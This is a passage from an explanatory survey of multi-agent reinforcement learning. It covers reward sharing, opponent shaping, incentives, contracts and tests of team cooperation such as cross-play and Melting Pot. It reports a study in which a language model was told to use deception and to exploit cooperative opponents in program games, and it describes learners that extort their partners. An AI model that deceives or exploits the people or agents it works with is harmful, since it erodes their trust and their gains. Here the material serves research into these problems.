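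| Number of agents | Largest share an agent can keep, benefit spread equally | Largest share an agent can keep, benefit to one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

The first column is calculated from 3/(n + 2), where n is the number of agents. As the group grows, each agent receives a smaller part of the benefit from another's cooperation and has less to offer in return. With 100 agents, the arrangement is almost a shared reward and has the same problem of noise. In the second column, each agent passes a quarter of its reward to the one agent whose cooperation helps it. In a third version, the agents are arranged in a circle and an agent's influence halves with each step around it. Agents can then keep about 43% of their reward however large the group becomes, and they need to share only with their two nearest neighbours.

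For games without such a simple pattern, Willis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest transfers. It has to check every joint action, so its running time roughly triples with each extra agent, reaching 86 seconds for 17 agents.

The agreement must bind both agents. If only A passes on a quarter of its reward, both still gain by defecting, and A ends up with 0.75 instead of 1. If only A passes on slightly more than a third, B does better by cooperating, but A still does better by defecting. A keeps about 2.67 and B receives about 1.33. Both earn more than they would from mutual defection, but A gets twice as much as B, and G is 4 instead of 6.

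An agent may also have reason not to agree to transfers. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, where a player that expects its opponent to give way can earn 4 by defecting, so it would reject transfers that leave it with 3.

### Penalising unequal rewards

Agents can also be given a preference about how their rewards compare. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which agent i's reward becomes

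u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_i − r_j, 0).

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma with inequity aversion, an agent that defects against a cooperator receives 4 − 4β, so it has no reason to defect if β is at least 1/4. This is the same fraction as before only by coincidence, and the effect is weaker because defecting is still better against a defector, earning 1 where cooperating earns −4α. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, whereas reward sharing can make cooperation the better choice in both cases.

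Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Because agents collect apples at different times, the method compares running totals in which older rewards count for less over time, so each agent must be able to see the others' totals. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although β is small, the penalty for being ahead applies at every step until the lead fades.

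In Cleanup, the guilt term worked best. Two of the five agents consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected far more than ordinary learners did. The envy term did not help. In Harvest, the envy term worked much better, even when only one agent had it. This version of the game let an agent fine another 50 points by giving up 1 of its own, and the agent with the envy term fined those that took too many apples. The apples lasted longer, but the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines.

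Delaying the penalty removed most of its benefit, which supports the researchers' explanation that it gives agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise become visible only much later. They also concede that agents with the guilt term are "quite exploitable", because the method works only if most of the group has it. A company could remove the term from its own robot and benefit from the restraint of other companies' robots.

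### Anticipating how others learn

Agents can keep their original rewards if they change how they learn. An ordinary learner treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, in which an agent also considers how its behaviour will affect the other agent's next learning step. With r_1 and r_2 as the agents' long-run rewards, agent 1's update is

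z_1′ = z_1 + ε [ ∇_1 r_1 + η (∇_2 r_1)ᵀ ∇_1∇_2 r_2 ].

The first term is the usual gradient. In the second, ∇_2 r_1 measures how agent 1's reward changes as agent 2's behaviour changes, ∇_1∇_2 r_2 measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and η is agent 2's assumed step size. The second term steers agent 2 towards learning what benefits agent 1.

The second term has no effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because neither agent can change what the other gains by defecting. In repeated play, an agent can change that gain by making its next move depend on the other's last one.

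Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated game in which each agent learned how likely it should be to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. Two cooperators earned −1 each per round and two defectors earned −2 each. If only one agent defected, it earned 0 and its partner earned −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners mostly learned to defect and earned about −2 each per round. Pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes this as evidence that the right learning rule can lead self-interested agents to the best outcome for the group.

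However, each LOLA agent steers its partner for its own benefit rather than to raise G, and this can turn into extortion. Suppose the agents repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Agent A always defects after B defects, but after B cooperates, A cooperates with probability x. Each time B cooperates, it gives up 1 now and gains 3x on average in the next round. If B values both rounds equally, it will learn to cooperate whenever x exceeds 1/3.

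| A's chance of cooperating after B cooperates | A's reward per round | B's reward per round | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

A earns more as x falls towards 1/3, while B and the team earn less. An ordinary learner will still cooperate, because cooperating earns it more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA earned more than an ordinary learner in their repeated game. This shows that anticipating the other agent's learning gives an agent an advantage, but not that LOLA used this particular strategy.

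Another problem arises when two agents both use LOLA to steer each other, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. LOLA agents can also move away from a stable joint behaviour that they should keep. The COLA method is meant to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. According to the summary in *LOQA* (2024), *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) instead mixes LOLA with a more cautious method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

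### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler rule. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. If A_i,t is agent i's advantage at step t, the agent learns from

A_i,t + βγ Σ_{j≠i} ( Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_i,k ) A_j,t.

Here β sets the strength of the correction, and γ makes distant steps count for less. If agent i has recently done better than average, the sum in brackets is positive and the rule reinforces actions that help the others. If agent i has done worse, the rule reinforces actions that harm them.

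For example, suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent i and +1 for its partner, and that βγ is 0.5. If agent i's past advantages add up to +2, the action's total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this rule also produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

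The rule fits into PPO with little change, so it can handle larger problems than LOLA. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents and applies opponent shaping to investment policy. The rule still needs an estimate of what the other agents gain from each action, and rival companies may have reason to hide their gains.

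### Learning to pay for help

An agent can also influence others by rewarding them directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, proposed LIO, in which each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network that decides how much to pay the others for their actions. Agent j learns from

r_j + Σ_{i≠j} p_ij,

where p_ij is the payment from agent i, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

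1. The agents play an episode and receive their rewards and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of both.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to increase its own reward from the game in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

The second episode matters because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. If paying were an ordinary action in the game, the agent would usually observe its cost immediately but not its benefit.

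Yang and colleagues tested LIO agents in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while others hold a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever. The best total is 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Standard policy-gradient agents ended with negative totals, while those that could give rewards to others as an ordinary action succeeded only sometimes.

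In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Their combined reward approached that of a single algorithm trained to control both agents. Late in training, however, the apple collector also wrongly rewarded attempts at cleaning that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer made that mistake.

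These results depended on both agents being able to reward each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation, with a combined reward of about −2 per round. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating, and the total was about −3. This is better for the pair than the −4 of mutual defection, but the gain can be very unequal. An incentive just above 1 is enough to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile. If that incentive is counted as a transfer from the LIO agent, the partner would earn about −2, as it would under mutual defection, and the LIO agent would earn about −1.

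Agents in LIO cannot refuse incentives from other agents, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others. An incentive can also reward behavior that harms a third party, because the agent giving it learns to increase only its own reward.

### Binding contracts

A contract lets agents agree on how to transfer reward among themselves before they act. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a transfer rule, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers apply automatically for the rest of the game. The agents can still choose any action, and the transfers always sum to zero.

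One example uses the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of −1, −3, 0 and −2. A contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other agent, so the payments cancel if both defect.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A −1, B −1 | A −1.5, B −1.5 |
| **A defects** | A −1.5, B −1.5 | A −2, B −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Both agents would sign, because each expects −2 without the contract and −1 with it. A fine of 1.5 makes each agent's reward half of G, but any fine above 1 would make cooperating the better choice.

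Christoffersen and colleagues proved that when agents can observe the full state and one of them proposes a contract from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats.

The alignment theorem helps explain why this works. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing. The proposer can therefore take everything above that amount, and its reward is

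G − Σ_{j≠i} (agent j's reward without a contract).

The subtracted sum is the same whichever contract the agent proposes, so the agent earns the most by proposing the one with the highest G.

By the same argument, the result can be very unfair. In the example, the proposer could also charge a signing fee of almost 1. It would then earn nearly 0, while the other agent would earn about −2, the same as without a contract. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this, because the guarantee then fails. An agent may act in ways that hurt the group to improve its position in a later negotiation.

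Christoffersen and colleagues developed MOCA, a method for training agents with contracts. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each is worth. They then keep their behaviour fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept. The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs each.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the best possible total reward at all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, MOCA almost always matched or beat a single algorithm trained to control all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separately trained agents did best because they had enough room to avoid competing. In the traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for each step of delay and ordinary cars lost 1, so the ambulance could gain by transferring points to the cars in exchange for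 letting it pass.

The researchers wrote the main terms of these contracts, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In Harvest, an agent had to pay the other agents whenever it took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In writing that rule, the researchers had already identified the harmful act, which is a large part of solving the problem. The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to use a well-designed contract, but they do not test whether agents could write one.

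They also assume perfect enforcement. An outside authority would have to collect the 1.5 fine in more than two thirds of cases, because the average fine has to exceed the gain of 1 from defecting. It would need to collect a fine of 10 in only a little over 10% of cases, but a mistaken fine would then do more damage. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, automatically executed "smart contracts" or programs that inspect one another before acting.

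### Agents that read each other's code

An agent that can read another agent's program may not need an outside authority, because it can choose to cooperate only if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied whether language models can do this in games where players submit programs that can read each other's code and then choose the moves.

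The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with all names replaced by meaningless ones. These scores show understanding, but predictions that are wrong about one time in eight would be a weak basis for an important agreement.

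The researchers then gave the language model Kimi-K2 one of three goals: maximise its score, maximise its score without deception or exploitation, or use deception where it helped. In each pairing, the agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Each program played ten rounds.

The experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Every type of agent generally did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately.

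To estimate which type would survive in a large population, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics. If x_i is the share of type i, f_i its average score and f̄ the average score of the whole population, then

dx_i/dt = x_i ( f_i − f̄ ).

A type spreads when it scores above the current average, even if its spread lowers that average, as happens with defectors in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

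In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better there because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game also requires planning moves on a grid. Tit-for-tat is also common in the text that language models learn from.

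This is limited evidence about real populations of agents. The dynamics were calculated from average scores between pairs of agents, with ten runs for each pairing, and all the agents used the same model. The programs also read their opponents' code much less after the first of the ten attempts and relied more on the history of play. The later cooperation may therefore result more from ordinary reciprocity than from the transparency that distinguishes open-source games.

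### Choosing what counts as the team's good

Even if agents can make and enforce an agreement, someone has to decide what it should achieve. Willis and colleagues and Christoffersen and colleagues both use the sum of the rewards as G. Adding rewards requires a common unit, so that a point is worth as much to one agent as to another. Companies can often use money, but it is harder to compare a company's profit with a patient's waiting time.

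A different G can change which acts count as cooperative. Suppose both agents in the original prisoner's dilemma are defecting and one switches to cooperation. The rewards change from 1 each to 0 for the cooperator and 4 for the defector. The sum rises from 2 to 4, but the lowest reward falls from 1 to 0, so a designer who judges the group by its worst-off member would count the switch as a loss.

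The sum of the rewards also doesn't determine how to divide the gains. Willis and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's rewards are all tripled. One set of transfers leaves both players with 6, while another leaves that player with about 9 and the other with about 3. The totals are almost identical, and one can argue that either division is fair.

Finally, G may leave out people who are affected by the agreement but have no say in it. If the two delivery companies used a binding contract to keep their prices high, both would earn more, so their combined reward would rise even though their customers paid more. G would reflect the customers' loss only if it included them.

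## How can one test whether the team is improving?

The first step after a designer chooses G is to record it separately from every reward the agents learn from. A local reward can rise while G falls, as in the narrow bridge example, and even an aligned reward can rise because another agent changed.

The record should come from test episodes in which the agents neither learn nor explore. Most algorithms explore less as training goes on, so G measured during training can rise just because the agents make fewer random moves. Using the same starting conditions for every test also prevents an easy set of episodes from being mistaken for progress. The designer should save copies of each agent at regular intervals, because the next test needs them.

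### Old and new agents in every combination

Comparing G before and after a period of training shows whether the team improved, but not which agents helped. Suppose a designer saves agents A and B at the start and end of the period and tests all four pairings of a saved A with a saved B. The table shows G for each.

| | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old A** | 10 | 12 |
| **New A** | 8 | 11 |

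The team's G rose from 10 to 11. But A's change lowered G by 2 with the old B and by 1 with the new B, while B's change raised G with either version of A. The best pair is the old A with the new B, which has a G of 12.

A's learning curve could have hidden this. If A's reward rose from 4 to 6 as G rose, A would seem to be learning to help. Recording A's reward in all four pairs shows where the rise came from. If the new A earns more than the old A with the same partner, its reward favours behaviour that hurts the team. Bringing back the old A would then help only temporarily, because further training would probably teach it the same behaviour again.

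The designer can also divide the improvement between the agents by averaging each one's effect over its two possible partners. This gives −1.5 for A and +2.5 for B, which add up to the team's gain of 1. These averages are the Shapley values of the agents' changes in behaviour.

Each number in the table is an average over many episodes, so small differences may be noise. If G has a standard deviation of 5 between independent episodes, each pair needs about 200 episodes before a difference of 1 is twice its standard error. The designer should also repeat the whole comparison for several training runs, since one run may be lucky.

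Larger teams have too many combinations of old and new members to test them all; ten agents with two versions each can form 1,024 teams. One can instead test the old team, the new team, the old team with one new member at a time, and the new team with one old member at a time. This takes 22 tests for ten agents, but it can miss effects that appear only when several particular agents change together.

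Old partners can also be unrepresentative. Suppose A signals to B with a red or a green light, and during training the two swap the meanings of the colours. G might be 10 for the old pair, 10 for the new pair and 0 for both mixed pairs. A's change then lowers G by 10 with the old B and raises it by 10 with the new B, although neither agent has become better or worse at the task. When a change raises G with one partner and lowers it with another, the designer can't call it good or bad without specifying the partner.

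### Sampling changes by one agent

The combination test examines only changes that training has already made. Estimating the degree of alignment, the share of changes by one agent that move its reward and G in the same direction, can reveal a bad reward earlier. In a simulator, a designer can do this in four steps:

1. Save a situation that the current team reached during play.
2. Run the episode to its end and record agent i's reward and G.
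3. Return to the saved situation, change only agent i's behaviour, and run the episode again with the same policies for the other agents and the same random numbers.
4. Note whether the reward and G moved in the same direction, then repeat with other situations, agents and changes.

The change can be a different action, a switch to an earlier copy of the agent, or a small adjustment to its neural network. Running each episode to its end matters in games like Harvest, where the damage from taking an apple comes later.

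If the reward and G agree in 320 of 400 independent samples, the estimated agreement rate is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.02. But randomness in the episodes can distort this estimate. If chance reverses the result of a tenth of the comparisons, a perfectly aligned reward will score 0.90, and one that always conflicts with G will score 0.10. Running each comparison several times and averaging the results reduces this error.

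The average change in G when the agent's reward rises is also useful to report. Suppose 100 changes raise the agent's reward, and 90 of them raise G by 1 while the other 10 lower it by 20. The degree of alignment is 0.90, but the average change in G is −1.1.

Repeating the test during training also covers situations that only trained agents reach, but the test can still miss harmful behaviour that the designer did not think to try. Because it changes one agent at a time, it would also miss harm like that caused by the double switch in the climb game.

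### Partners from other training runs

A team can improve at working together by developing habits that no other partner would understand. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. If run k produces agents A_k and B_k, the two scores to compare are

self-play = the average of G(A_k, B_k)

cross-play = the average of G(A_k, B_m) for k ≠ m.

A large gap between them means that the agents depend on conventions specific to their own run.

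*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but agents from different runs usually settle on different levers and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can single out without agreeing beforehand.

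Their training method, Other-Play, finds such choices by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of a game. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and must give hints. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so each agent trained with its own random relabelling of them. This prevents a pair from agreeing, for example, that a hint about blue means "play your first card".

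Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods. SAD was the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time. The extra task was to predict which cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play but very differently in cross-play. A designer who will always use agents that trained together can accept a low cross-play score, because the team still earns about 24. The cross-play score matters if someone may replace one agent or retrain it separately, or if the agents will work with people.

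In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, the self-play agent had scored 20.99, not far below the 22.07 average for the best Other-Play method. Other-Play therefore scored higher in both tests, but the small gap in cross-play gave little indication of how large the gap would be with people.

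*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) also shows, in three-player Hanabi, that cross-play can overstate how well agents will work with other kinds of partner. Off-belief learning scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play, and nearly matched its own self-play score of 23.38. With Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate people, it scored 13.88, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play, a much smaller gain.

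### How far cross-play results can be trusted

Researchers usually run cross-play between copies of one program that differ only in their random seeds, but separate developers would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in Yokai, another cooperative game. They compared 22 implementations of Other-Play that varied in details such as the network and learning settings. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, so the extra variation made no clear difference.

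That result covers one game, one training method, and only implementations that had already learned the game. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of the 22 implementations because the self-play scores were too low. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) treats cross-play between different algorithms as a separate measure, since agents trained by the same method may share habits that others lack.

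The number of training runs also matters. In one implementation, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. Eight runs can form 28 pairs, 18 of which include at least one weak run. The 28 results are not independent, because each run appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each run in only one pairing per implementation when they estimated the uncertainty.

An agent that will work with people should be tested with partners that play like people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained substitute players on more than 147,000 human games of Hanabi. The substitutes first learned to imitate the recorded moves, then improved through reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the human style. Developers must register an evaluation in advance and can play with the substitutes only through a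 controlled server, for 1,000 games, which makes it harder to tune an agent to them. The researchers conclude from their baseline tests that agents compatible with people are still very hard to produce with current methods.

However, the substitute players represent one particular community, because all their training games came from a single website whose players follow similar conventions. An agent could do well with them and still confuse people who have just learned the game.

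*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead generates partners from known limits on human perception and movement. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play. Two other methods that train with partner populations did worse when the procedure for generating test partners changed, so a ranking based on one set of partners may not hold for another. A planned study will test whether the cross-play rankings hold with people.

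Most of these tests use pairs. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the cooking game Overcooked to larger groups, where an agent must work with familiar teammates and strangers at once. In games with two, three and five players, its training method, N-XPlay, balanced these demands better than self-play did.

### Melting Pot

When agents have different interests, an unfamiliar partner may be selfish as well as hard to understand. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests for such situations, based on 21 games that include Harvest and Cleanup. Agents can train in each game, but never with the other agents reserved for testing, called the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also assumes that agents already know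 the game, so that the test measures how they cope with unfamiliar agents.

Leibo and colleagues explain the tests using the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know how popular they will be. In visitor tests, the agents being tested are a minority and may have to follow the customs of others. In resident tests, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. In universalization tests, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

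High training scores often did not carry over to the tests. In two coordination games, some agents trained on a shared reward did about as well in training as agents trained on their own rewards, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperative partners in training, so defectors could exploit them. Shared-reward agents did worse overall, but in Cleanup they were the only ones that learned to do significantly better than random agents.

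The universalization tests also showed that some agents depended on a fixed division of labour. In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm scored well in training and in the other tests but badly when copies of one agent had to do every job. This may not matter to a designer who always deploys the whole team, but it would if a robot could break down and leave its job to the others.

A 2024 contest applied the same approach to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams wrote agents for situations such as haggling and organising a strike. On new scenarios, the agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent.

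Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the scenarios available during development. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have been overfitted to those scenarios, a failure that held-out tests are meant to expose. Every agent used Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

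### What the total leaves out

Even with suitable partners, a total can hide who gained and whether the gain can last. Three of the measures that Perolat and colleagues tracked in Harvest make this visible. If agent i collects a total reward R_i in an episode of T steps, and there are N agents, then

efficiency = (R_1 + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i)

sustainability = the average over agents of the mean time at which each one collects a reward.

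They average efficiency and sustainability over episodes. The equality formula assumes that rewards are not negative.

Suppose four agents collect 40 apples. Equality is 1 if each collects ten and 0.25 if one agent collects all 40, although efficiency is the same in both cases. Sustainability is about 500 if the agents collect the apples evenly over 1,000 steps. It drops to about 100 if they collect them all evenly in the first 200 steps, a sign that the orchard may be empty for the rest of the episode.

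These measures can move in different directions. When Perolat and colleagues allowed only one of twelve agents to use the beam that removes others, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the rest. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could keep one another out. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) found that when all the agents in a water-management problem cooperated, one communication method produced a higher total and greater sustainability than similar methods, but lower equality.

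No single measure is enough. Four agents that collect only one apple each have a perfect equality score of 1, even though the team collects little. A team average can also hide a member that contributes little. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) trained teams of two identical learners in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* and found that the better one usually scored about 0.13 while the other stayed near zero. Part of that gap comes from sorting the two by their results, but a designer would still want to know about it.

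Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background population's rewards. Agents could raise their score by taking rewards from the background agents, so Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the background agents fare. On average, background agents earned more alongside agents trained on a shared reward, even though the agents trained this way had lower main scores overall. Which agents look better therefore depends on whose rewards G includes.

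G can also be a poor proxy for the ability a designer wants to measure. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Melting Pot contest with 23 teams. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 test scenarios with the forms of cooperation it required. The highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of the forms of cooperation analysed, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at following conventions and returning favours. According to the organisers, the winner used hand-written rules for specific games.

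Tešić and colleagues inferred these abilities from a statistical model. They kept only seven of the 16 labels, and some forms of cooperation appeared in few scenarios, so each entry's ability profile is uncertain. They recommend clearer labels and more scenarios for each form of cooperation. A designer could then see whether a higher total comes from better cooperation or from tasks that an agent could do alone.
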